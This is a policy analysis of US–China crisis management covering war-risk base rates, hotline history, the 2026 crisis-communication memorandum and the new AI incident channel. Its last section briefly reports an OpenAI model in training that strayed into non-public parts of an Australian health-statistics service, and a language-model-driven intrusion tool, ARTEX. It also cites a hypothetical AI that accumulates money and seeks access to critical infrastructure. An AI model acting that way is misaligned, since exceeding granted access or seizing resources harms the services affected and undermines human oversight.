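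Starting from what happened in other countries' crises would be more sensible than assuming that all rates are equally likely, but the same database supports very different starting points. Rao's figure for crises since 1945 is 17 percent. Iakhnis and James fitted a statistical model to 470 crises since 1918 and estimated a 3.9 percent chance of full-scale war for a typical crisis outside the Middle East. A typical crisis in this sense can be much safer than the average, because the average includes the unusually dangerous ones. Iakhnis and James describe their results as illustrative, so the 3.9 percent should not be given much weight on its own.

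If we give the starting estimates of 17 percent and 3.9 percent the same weight as evidence from ten US–China crises, an arbitrary but reasonable choice, then adding three peaceful crises would lower them to about 13 percent and 3 percent. People who started from these two estimates would still be far apart.

Twelve peaceful crises would do more than three to narrow disagreement about the risk of war. If the risk were 2 percent per crisis, the chance of three peaceful endings in a row would be 94 percent. If it were 20 percent, the chance would be 51 percent, so three peaceful endings favour the lower figure by less than two to one. For twelve peaceful endings, the chances are 78 percent and 7 percent, which favours the lower figure by about eleven to one. That would be fairly strong evidence if war really could have broken out in all twelve cases. But the longer lists of crises mainly add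 milder cases, and a mild crisis that ended peacefully is little evidence of how a severe one would end.

Waiting for more cases will not solve the problem either. The upper bound would fall below 5 percent only after 59 crises in a row without a war. The thirteen cases on the longer list came about six years apart on average, and at that rate 59 crises would take more than three centuries.

### What never reaches the lists

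The formulas assume that the listed crises are a fair sample, which they are not. Some definitions separate wars from the crises that led to them, as with Korea, which makes crises look safer than they were. But most tense encounters end within hours and nobody lists them, which makes crises look more dangerous. In 2009 the Pentagon said that its ships and aircraft regularly operated in China's exclusive economic zone without incident, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An estimate of how often a risky encounter leads to war should include all those uneventful patrols, and the risk for each is tiny.

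Iakhnis and James searched news archives month by month for near crises. About half of their candidates failed the first stage of review, and only about a quarter of those that reached the second stage went straight into the dataset. Mild cases rarely make headlines, and Iakhnis and James are less sure they found them all in the early decades. Mild AI incidents will rarely make headlines either. Neither government may ever notice an AI agent that strays into a foreign company's network and causes no harm, so the known incidents will tend to be the worse ones.

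The cases also influenced one another, so a formula that treats them as independent exaggerates how much they can reveal. American leaders were more careful in Vietnam because of the Korean War, and Chinese officials kept students off the streets in 2001 because of the 1999 protests. These lessons may have made later crises safer. But the US decision to send carriers in 1996 also encouraged China to build forces that would make another Taiwan crisis more dangerous, so no single correction to the formula would fit all the cases. The clearest exaggeration is counting 1995 and 1996 as separate peaceful outcomes, since the same governments were arguing over the same dispute within a single year.

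Survivorship is the hardest bias to deal with. The cases available for study are those that ended without disaster, and a big enough disaster would leave few people to study it. Suppose a crisis had a one-in-five chance of nuclear catastrophe, and a catastrophe would leave only a tenth of the world's historians alive and working. Averaged over the possible outcomes by their probability, about 98 percent of the historians still working afterwards would be looking back on a peaceful outcome, although the chance of peace was only 80 percent. The absence of a nuclear war between the United States and China is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

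The problem is much smaller for limited clashes. If American and Chinese ships had fired on each other in 2009 and killed fifty sailors, funerals, official protests and newspaper reports would have followed, and the clash would be on every list. Even a war as deadly as the Korean War left many historians alive to record it. We can therefore take the absence of any known battle between the two countries' forces in the crises since 1995 more or less at face value, as real evidence that they can get through a confrontation without shooting at each other. Covert action is an exception, because two governments could exchange damaging cyberattacks and both have reasons to keep quiet.

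The record also includes near misses, however the crisis ended. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its pilot regained control, and anyone can take that into account without knowing how many similar flights ended well.

### From the risk of a crisis to the risk of a war

A small risk becomes a large one if governments run it often enough. If the risk stays the same each time and the crises are independent:

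chance of at least one war = 1 − (1 − risk per crisis)^crises

If each crisis has a 5 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through ten without a war is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance of at least one war. A leader could know that each crisis would very probably end well, even though the risk of war across all ten was higher than anyone should accept.

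Forecasts of war between the United States and China usually cover a period of years, so comparing them with a risk per crisis requires guessing how many crises will occur in that period. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of war in the next decade at 10 percent. That implies a risk of about 5 percent per crisis if the forecaster expects two crises, and about 2 percent if the forecaster expects five. Two people who give the same chance of war could therefore disagree about how well the governments handle crises.

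The Quincy Institute's 2026 manual describes a growing risk of a severe crisis, and Swaine wrote in 2024 that strategic competition was greatly increasing the likelihood of one. Both warnings are at least partly about how often crises happen. If the risk of war in each crisis stayed at 5 percent but a decade brought four crises instead of two, the chance of war over the decade would rise from about 10 percent to 19 percent. AI could have a similar effect by creating new ways for crises to start, even if it made none of them harder to handle.

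The historical count can do little to settle disagreements between forecasters. By the same 5 percent standard, Swaine's nine cases are compatible with any risk from about 0.6 percent to 43 percent per crisis. The International Crisis Group thought full-scale war would remain unlikely even after another collision like the one in 2001. A forecaster who took "unlikely" to mean 2 percent and one who took it to mean 20 percent could both cite Swaine's cases in support.

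### What case studies can add

A count records only the outcome of each crisis, so it treats 1955 and 2001 as the same because neither led to war. A case study can show how close the governments came to fighting and what held them back. It also provides more than one observation per crisis. In 2001, for example, the White House refused to send carriers and China chose to deal with the crew first, and either government could have chosen differently.

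Swaine, in *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, argues that leaders in both countries showed considerable restraint at crucial moments in all three Taiwan Strait crises, the embassy bombing and the collision, even when their rhetoric was heated. He notes that Beijing pursued limited objectives in all five. His account is more informative than a count of five peaceful outcomes, because it suggests why those crises ended peacefully and when a future one might not. Swaine thinks restraint depends heavily on how leaders see their adversary and what they believe is at stake. A government that feared a decisive AI breakthrough might regard the stakes as unlimited.

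Even scholars who build datasets have moved in this direction. James, who helped compile the list of 86 near crises, co-wrote *Tipping Points* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues), which examines why some near crises become full crises and others do not. He also co-wrote *Understanding Near Crises and Escalation in World Politics* (Lobell, James and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle describes its approach as mixed-methods, meaning that it combines different kinds of evidence.

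In a case study, a historian who knows how the crisis ended can always find a reason why. Comparing cases with different outcomes helps guard against this. In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, Jost compares the 2001 collision with a 1962 scare over a possible Nationalist invasion from Taiwan and the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. He argues that China is more likely to miscalculate when its security institutions are fragmented, so that information does not reach the leaders, or siloed, so that agencies do not share what they know, than when they are integrated.

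That argument would help explain why, in 2001, the Foreign Ministry promised access to the American crew before the military was ready to grant it. It is also a reason for officials preparing for an AI incident to find out which Chinese agency would tell the leadership what an AI system had done, and whether any other agency could check that account.

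## American and Chinese ideas of crisis management, and the record of hotlines

American and Chinese officials disagree about what a hotline is for. Americans see it as a way to stop a crisis from getting worse, so they expect it to work when relations are worst. Chinese officials have repeatedly agreed to set up hotlines and then declined to use them in a crisis. The reasons lie partly in how people in each country think about crises and partly in how the two governments make decisions.

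### What each side means by managing a crisis

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, condensed the scholarly advice on handling a crisis into eight principles, which Swaine adapted for his 2006 chapter. The first is to keep direct channels open and send clear, specific signals. Others include pursuing limited aims, escalating slowly, letting some provocations pass and leaving the other side a dignified way to back down. This advice suits governments that mainly want the danger to end. Swaine warns that most of it might be entirely inappropriate for a government that wants the other side to back down unilaterally.

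Wu Xinbo finds that China puts sovereignty and national dignity first in a crisis and places great weight on symbolic gestures. He describes the American approach as more utilitarian, with a strong emphasis on direct communication. The Hainan talks of 2001 fit this contrast, since the Americans wanted their crew back and the Chinese wanted an apology. But Wu also thinks both governments press for concessions in ways that raise the tension, and that both have to satisfy a domestic audience.

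The Quincy Institute's manual is based largely on more than 15 years of simulations and discussions that Swaine and Johnston ran with a Beijing foundation connected to the Chinese military. Chinese participants tended to explain an event by asking who was to blame, and they looked to history for lessons. The Americans tended to ignore the history and treat the event as a problem to solve.

A government that blames the other side for a crisis may treat talking as a favour the other side has to earn. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Defence Minister Wei Fenghe refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), a study of why Beijing leaves these calls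 unanswered.

The two sides also disagree about what to discuss. In official military talks, Chinese representatives have resisted improving crisis management without also discussing crisis prevention, by which they mean changing the American policies that they think cause crises. The Americans accept that causes matter but don't want every meeting to become an argument about basic policy. From the Chinese point of view, the problem is the surveillance flights that lead to a collision, and a phone line for use afterward does nothing about them.

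### Where Chinese authors disagree

Swaine explains that most Chinese people understand a crisis as above all dangerous, much as Americans do. In *weiji*, the Chinese word for crisis, *ji* means a critical or incipient moment. Some Americans mistakenly read the word as a combination of "danger" and "opportunity", and so believe that Chinese leaders go into a crisis looking for gains.

Swaine did find some differences of emphasis. Some Chinese analysts thought crises were a normal product of international competition and differed from ordinary times only in intensity. Some also thought crises often began in domestic politics and could last a long time. He doubted that these views were widespread or had much effect on how China handled real confrontations.

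Freeman and McFarland describe a more aggressive way of thinking, citing Chinese experts who present a crisis as a chance to signal resolve and gain bargaining leverage. Chinese military strategists began refining a concept of "escalation control" about 25 years ago. The military's approach today appears to draw on a related idea, "effective control", which allows China to escalate on purpose to improve its position.

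These accounts are twenty years apart, and the later one relies more on military thinkers, so both could be accurate. The Quincy manual also suggests that the Chinese military may favour escalation more than the Foreign Ministry does. But American military doctrine stresses initiative too, and officers in both countries sometimes assume that they can control escalation. Some of the apparent national difference may therefore be a difference between soldiers and diplomats. If so, it matters a great deal whether a leader listens first to the military or to the diplomats.

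Chinese scholars give different reasons for their government's reluctance to use hotlines. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were evenly matched, but that China is weaker than the United States and so cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University puts more weight on nuclear strategy, arguing that Beijing cares more about being able to retaliate, and about keeping its forces secret, than about reassuring Washington. Wu Xinbo is much more favourable to communication. He credits it with helping to contain the 1996 crisis and wants the two governments to talk more about how each handles crises.

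If Hu is right, China should become more willing to talk as its forces catch up with those of the United States. China refused to talk in 2022 and 2023, when its military was far stronger than in 2001. This is some evidence against Hu's view, though the United States still had many more nuclear weapons.

### How Beijing decides

Outsiders understand the Chinese process only dimly, as the Quincy manual concedes, but it gives a probable sequence for a crisis that begins with a military action:

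1. Front-line forces report to one of the military's five regional commands.
2. The regional command reports to the Office of International Military Cooperation, which handles the military's foreign contacts.
3. That office reports to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that coordinates foreign policy.
4. The head of the commission's own office probably decides whether to tell Xi Jinping.
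5. In a serious crisis Xi makes all the key decisions himself, after consulting senior party colleagues, advisers and officers.

One well-informed Chinese participant said that Xi would probably become involved only if someone had died or fired a shot.

Simulations suggest that before Chinese leaders contact Washington, they want to know who is to blame, whether the incident could have been an accident, and whether it happened near Chinese territory or close to an important political date. They want to know whether the American reaction is excessive for what is at stake, and whether a third country such as Japan has done something similar at about the same time. They also want to agree on a general line and on how things should stand when the crisis is over.

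Junior Chinese officials have little reason to reply before the top leaders have decided what to say, and that decision may take days or longer. According to Freeman and McFarland, an official who spoke to a foreign government without instructions could face accusations of foreign influence. A slow first response from Beijing is therefore weak evidence of hostility, because the response would be slow in any case.

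Decisions have probably become somewhat faster since 2001. Senior civilian leaders are now likely to have live video from the scene, and some urgent intelligence can go straight to the top leadership. But Xi's purges have given subordinates more reason to avoid challenging him, and the Quincy manual describes a persistent reluctance to pass bad news to superiors. A system this centralised could do very little until Xi had decided, and then act quickly.

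An AI incident might not follow this sequence. If it began in a company's data centre, the first people to know might have no connection with the military. If nobody had died or fired a shot, the news might take longer to reach Xi. Chinese leaders might also need longer to determine whether it was an accident. Their first reply could easily take longer than the half-day Prueher waited.

### How Washington decides

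The US National Security Council brings the main foreign policy and defence agencies together and gives the president options. China set up a body with a similar name in 2013, but it deals mainly with domestic security and the survival of the regime, so American officials will not find their counterparts there.

Lower-level American officials also have more freedom to act. This saves time but lets one part of the government speak before the rest has agreed on a policy, as the Pacific Command did in 2001.

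The Quincy manual criticizes American leaders for tending to take Chinese silence as a hostile act and for trying to arrange a call between the two presidents early on. A call made before the Chinese government has decided what happened can push its president into a rigid, accusatory position that is hard to leave. Clinton's attempt to telephone Jiang two days after the Belgrade bombing may have carried this risk, though Jiang avoided it by not taking the call.

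Each side also tends to discount the signals that the other takes most seriously. Americans may treat a verbal warning as a bluff if no Chinese forces move. Chinese leaders see the movement of American forces as the most credible signal of what Washington intends, and may ignore a reassuring message that comes with it. The American military likes to move important ships and aircraft into position early, to give the president more choices. If a president sent a carrier and a conciliatory letter on the same day, Beijing might respond only to the carrier.

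Chinese players in the simulations distinguished between humanitarian help and sovereignty. They would let foreigners search for missing crew in waters that China regards as its own, but not recover the aircraft. China acted similarly in 2001, when it was willing to discuss the crew long before it would discuss the plane. American officials who knew of this distinction could at least make the humanitarian request first, since it would be easier for China to grant.

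American and Chinese ideas of crisis management have some common ground. Early in a crisis, Chinese players have proposed that neither side should benefit at the other's expense, that each should give full notice before acting, and that nobody should change the situation on the ground in the long term. These rules are compatible with Johnston's principles, though they may sound self-serving coming from the side that is comfortable with the existing situation. In unofficial talks, scholars and former officials from both countries have agreed on a version of the manual's 13 guidelines, one of which is not to assume that an early failure to respond is hostile. Officials have discussed many of the guidelines in their own talks but have not reached a final agreement.

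### The record of the hotlines

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis and used it dozens of times. Freeman and McFarland suggest that this experience taught American officials to expect the other side to treat a hotline message as urgent and reply quickly.

The first links with China date from 1998. The two governments signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in January and announced a secure phone link between the presidents in April. American defence officials proposed a separate military line, the Defense Telephone Link, in the early 2000s, but China did not agree to it until February 2008. In 2014 the two sides added a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities and another on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet. They added video to the defence link in 2015 and set up a cybercrime hotline in 2016.

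| Occasion | American attempt at contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade bombing, 1999 | Clinton tries to call Jiang on the presidential link | They speak five days later |
| Hainan collision, 2001 | Prueher asks the Foreign Ministry for a meeting | He waits ten to twelve hours |
| Chinese seizure of an underwater drone, 2016 | American radio messages ask for its return | The Chinese ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
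| War scare, autumn 2020 | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, uses the Defense Telephone Link | He reaches his Chinese counterpart and reassures him |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Austin and Milley try to reach their counterparts | Neither succeeds |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Austin calls on the Defense Telephone Link | Wei refuses the call |

This is a poor record, but only some of these cases tested a hotline. In 2001 Prueher asked for a meeting through ordinary diplomatic channels. In the 2016 drone case the Americans used a ship's radio, and the Defense Telephone Link seems to have gone unused. Routine calls that went smoothly would also attract less attention than a refusal during a crisis.

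Milley's successful call in 2020 is the most informative case. Chinese leaders feared an attack, so they had a strong reason to listen to someone who could rule it out. Retired officers and scholars in unofficial talks had already told the Pentagon about these fears, which helped the Americans know what to say. In 2023, the US had already shot down the balloon and Chinese leaders had no comparable fear of attack. A call would mostly have been a chance for Austin to complain.

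Freeman and McFarland infer that the two governments may have different ideas of what counts as a genuine crisis. If Beijing answers when it thinks an attack may be imminent, the hotline could work in the most dangerous cases even though it fails in milder ones. The evidence for this is a single call in 2020, when the American message was unusually easy to deliver because it was simple, true and welcome.

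### Suspending contact, then negotiating more of it

China has usually responded to a crisis by suspending military contacts and later negotiating new ones. The talks that produced the presidential link began after the 1996 Taiwan crisis. In 2014 the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged links to the military, and China pulled out of a joint working group on cybersecurity, but the two militaries still agreed on their two memoranda that year. In 2020, after Washington closed the Chinese consulate in Houston and China expelled American journalists, the two countries set up a working group on crisis communications.

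The sequence suggests that Chinese officials value hotline negotiations mainly as a way to repair relations, whatever happens to the hotline afterwards. It does not prove that each crisis caused the next agreement. The United States, for example, had been asking for the defence link for years before 2008.

They can also withhold military talks selectively. By August 2021 American and Chinese diplomats, climate officials and trade officials were talking again, but the Carnegie Endowment noted that Beijing still seemed reluctant to reopen its crisis channels. After Pelosi's visit the following year, China suspended talks with the United States, including the MMCA meetings, the South China Morning Post reported. Talks between Xi and Biden later helped to restore them.

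### Seatbelts for speeders

Americans complain that China signs agreements on communication and then doesn't pick up the phone. Freeman and McFarland cite experts who say that Chinese leaders see hotlines and codes of conduct as "seatbelts for speeders". A driver who feels protected may drive faster, and American commanders who expect a phone call to smooth over any accident may send their ships and planes closer to China. Rules for safe encounters also imply that American forces have a right to be there, which Beijing disputes.

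The record offers little support for the first part of this argument, that the United States would act more cautiously without reliable crisis channels. It resumed its surveillance flights five weeks after the Hainan collision, although the existing channels had just proved of little use. American forces also kept operating near China during later suspensions of contact.

The point about legitimacy is harder to answer, because an agreement on how aircraft should behave off the Chinese coast does treat the presence of American aircraft there as normal. Washington presumably likes that about it. Some Chinese officers go further and argue that keeping Washington uncertain helps to deter it, according to the Quincy manual. By that reasoning, leaving a hotline call unanswered can be useful. But it also leaves the Americans uncertain after an accident, when China may want them to believe its explanation.

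Freeman and McFarland still want Washington to keep negotiating, but to stop counting on an answer. They recommend channels that China would have less reason to suspend. One model is the quiet talks between American and Chinese officials that began under Eisenhower and lasted until Kissinger's visit in 1971, even though neither government recognised the other. They also favour a proposal by Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for a text-based hotline on which a junior officer could confirm that a message had arrived without having to answer it.

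Ruhl's idea fits the Chinese system well, because officials could confirm receipt before anyone had decided who was to blame. It would help when silence comes from slow decisions, but would do little about a deliberate refusal like Wei's. The Quincy manual proposes a different remedy for misread signals, a "non-conversation" channel in which one or two trusted people on each side, ideally former officials, could speak frankly without committing their governments. Such a channel has existed before, but there is none today.

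### The 2026 memorandum

In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect.

Contacts improved in 2026. The MMCA working group met in Hawaii in late May, two weeks after President Trump visited China. China Daily's *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026) used the occasion to repeat the Chinese argument that Washington should deal with the causes of tension. At an event in July, a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, said that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Robson (2026), a reporter for *Stars and Stripes*. At the same event, the Chinese ambassador listed four "red lines", beginning with Taiwan.

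Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing better communication channels. They ended the visit by agreeing that their militaries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", in Xinhua's words. During the visit, the leaders also agreed to set up the AI incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the Chinese statement was only a page long and light on details.

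Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reported that American and Chinese military officials met on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. Although the Pentagon calls this working group annual and the two sides set it up in 2020, this was its fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

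By the middle of the month the memorandum was running late. The Russian news item *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that divisions within the American administration were slowing the talks. The negotiators were trying to agree before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. If the report is right, the delay this time came at least partly from Washington, which is usually the side pressing for such agreements.

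Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should be involved in decisions about military AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). The two militaries held their annual MMCA session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) mentions plans for 2027 and a review of the 2014 rules on safe encounters, but not the new memorandum. Neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December.

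The planned memorandum covers both "communication", which Americans have usually stressed, and "prevention", which matters more to the Chinese. As with "very sorry" in 2001, the wording may help both governments to sign while they still disagree about whether prevention means avoiding collisions or ending the American operations that lead to them. The text has not been published, so it is impossible to tell whether the memorandum would oblige anyone to answer a call.

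## Decision time, and the 2026 channel for AI incidents

The three crises since 1995 moved slowly compared with how fast people now expect AI to move. The Taiwan crisis lasted ten months, a week passed before the two presidents spoke about the Belgrade bombing, and diplomats needed 11 days to free the American crew in 2001. Writers who think AI makes these crises the wrong comparison often cite this difference in speed.

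This argument conflates three clocks. The event clock measures how quickly the damage occurs. The attribution clock measures how long it takes to establish who or what caused the event and whether it was deliberate. The leaders' clock measures how long a government can wait before it loses something important by waiting.

### What the old timescales measure

| Crisis | Event clock | Attribution clock | Leaders' clock |
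|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Ten months, with exercises announced in advance | No delay: China announced its own missile tests | Days or weeks, set by China's published schedule |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Over before Beijing heard of it | Washington admitted dropping the bombs within a day; the two sides never agreed on intent | No deadline once the bombs had fallen |
| Hainan, 2001 | 26 minutes from collision to landing | Both sides soon treated it as an accident; they never agreed on fault | No fixed deadline, though China held the crew |

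The governments took a week in 1999 and 11 days in 2001, but these figures don't show how much time they had. Both events happened much too fast for any leader to influence. Afterwards, both sides could respond slowly because nothing further was about to happen. A fast event does not necessarily force a fast decision, and on this point the old cases are more useful than the sceptics allow.

AI is shortening the event clock, at least for cyberattacks. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to break into computer systems, though its makers presented it as a security-testing tool. Some intruders who used it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to the FBI notice reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Attackers with little technical skill could also use it to run several complex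 operations at once.

The same notice gives reasons to think AI will lengthen the time it takes to attribute an attack. The developer removed ARTEX from the internet in October, but other people had already copied and modified it, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed installations. The skill shown in an attack is a weaker clue to who was behind it when a novice can get that skill from a tool. AI may also help investigators by searching logs faster than people can, but it cannot establish what a foreign government intended.

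The time leaders would have to decide is the hardest to judge. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reported that by December the FBI was recommending automatic containment of AI-driven attacks, with human approval for payments. Containment means cutting off the affected systems, which a defender can do without knowing who the attacker is. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, but it can usually wait, so a government can automate its defences without automating its decision to strike back.

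Waiting becomes dangerous when the damage is continuing and only the other side can stop it, or when an attack is disabling the forces a government would need to respond. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system in a third country that starts accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. In that scenario, Washington and Beijing might have only minutes to work together. The example shows that such a case is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

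AI therefore makes events unfold faster, probably makes it take longer to establish what caused them, and reduces the time leaders have to decide only in some kinds of crisis. The worst case is one in which a leader has to act within an hour but investigators need a week to establish the cause.

### The outages of November 2026

In November, the United States had an unplanned test of how quickly it can attribute an incident. Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026) reported in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* that technology failures hit the country on every weekday from Thursday 12 November to the following Tuesday. The failures included a nationwide halt to air travel, a Microsoft outage that affected email, trouble in the banking system, and a disruption to the network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's largest spy agency.

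The FBI's warning about ARTEX happened to come out in the middle of this. It was in the news by 14 November, the day after the flights stopped (IANS, *FBI warns AI tool can speed up cyberattacks*, 2026), and it gave people who feared an attack an official description of how one might work.

Officials then made the speculation worse. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, gave different explanations for the four-hour halt to flights. Mullin said on television that AI might have been responsible, citing conversations with technology executives he did not name (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*).

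On 18 November senior officials gave a House committee a more consistent account. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the outages were separate and caused by maintenance and technical changes (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). Mullin was now "98 percent confident" that no adversary had hacked the systems. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said there was no sign of malicious activity in any of the incidents, but the bureau would keep working with other agencies until it was "120 percent sure".

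It had taken six days from the first failure to reach this point, even though the systems were American, the FBI's cyber teams had been involved from the first day, and no attacker was hiding the evidence. Officials may have known more in private, and Clayton had explained the NSA outage a day earlier. But if the same government had needed to decide within hours whether a rival was attacking it, its cabinet would have given it conflicting answers.

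The 2 percent doubt was easy to accept because all the planes had landed safely. Trump was also about to meet Xi in Shenzhen, which gave both governments a reason to prefer an innocent explanation. If the same failures had happened in August 2022, when Chinese missiles were flying over Taiwan, maintenance would have been a harder explanation to accept.

Clayton told the committee that organisations were patching and upgrading their systems more often, which he attributed to advances in computing and software. If AI finds flaws faster, engineers have to install fixes faster, and some of those fixes will cause failures. AI could then produce both more real attacks and more accidental failures that look like attacks, so it would be unsafe to assume by default that a disruption was either one. In a small example from November, officials blamed technical problems for most of the disruptions, but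 the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

### From Geneva to the incident channel

If AI makes it harder to tell an accident from an attack, a government that knows which one happened needs a quick way to inform the other. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for this purpose, after more than two years without official talks on AI.

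Biden and Xi agreed to the earlier talks in November 2023, and officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the talks achieved little because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation turned to politics and trade.

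That account is probably a little unfair to the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator among the Chinese agencies that played a supporting role. It attributes the difficulty to the two sides' different aims. The Chinese government treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

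Biden and Xi did produce one result later that year in Lima, when both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made this conditional on the other doing the same. Each already thought it a good idea, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. According to the Asia Society, the Geneva talks lapsed when the administration changed in Washington.

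MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of interest to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing the next month. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed that the two leaders had agreed on talks between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke more narrowly of a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

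Reuters sources expected Bessent to lead the American side, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, predicted that the first meeting would try to define basic terms such as "frontier model". American and Chinese teams had held AI talks by 21 September, alongside trade talks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

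The agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

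The texts also use different words for the technology. The White House writes "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Few people would call the software that steers a small drone a super intelligence, so after a collision, a government that did not want to discuss it could say that the channel was for something else. The difference in wording may, however, be only a matter of style.

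### What nobody has settled

Trump and Xi reached a further understanding in Shenzhen in November, known so far mainly from Bessent's description. Lawder and Chiacu quote him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording would cover almost everything an armed drone does, while the second would leave out most of the small encounters that might start a crisis. Both go beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Keeping a human involved would also give leaders a little more time, although a person who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation adds little.

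It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, neither appeared to have announced that it had happened. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel has larger gaps. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it, which incidents either side should report, or what should happen after an alert. Bessent has said that each government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Such a warning is useful after an accident if the country responsible knows what it has done. It would not have helped much in November, because the only useful message from Beijing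 would have been a denial, and Americans who suspected an attack would not have believed it.

The threshold for sending an alert is hard to set because most AI incidents do little harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in training got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to decide whether such an incident warranted an alert. A low threshold would produce so many embarrassing admissions that officials would soon ignore them, while a high one might delay the first alert until after serious harm, such as a blackout.

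How well the channel works at night could depend on staffing. In 2001 China's Foreign Ministry had nobody available to see the American ambassador. Treasury and trade officials, who have led much of the recent diplomacy on AI, do not usually run round-the-clock watch centres. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* separately objects to the Treasury's role because Treasury officials have no expertise in AI safety.

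### Four functions, and the case against a treaty

Godek and Elmgren have the most developed proposal for filling these gaps. Their AI Risk and Incident Dialogue would do four things:

1. Agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Share information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules.
3. Set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

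A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing military channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

The definitions would have to come first, because nobody can apply a reporting threshold without them. Including industry is also sensible, since a company will often be the first to know about an incident. The review is the weakest part, because China refused to discuss the 2001 collision under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the model for this proposal.

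Their proposal is much more modest than a treaty limiting AI, which R Street opposes outright, citing two precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships for about a decade, until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without limits, while the other signatories had planned their navies around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks compliance would be even harder to verify for AI, because AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage and a research programme that obeys the rules looks the same as one that breaks them.

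MacCarthy and Schonander also want an exchange of technical practice with no bargaining, mostly because they think the two sides do not yet trust each other enough for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, would go further and seek agreements that constrain China's development of AI and modestly limit American capabilities.

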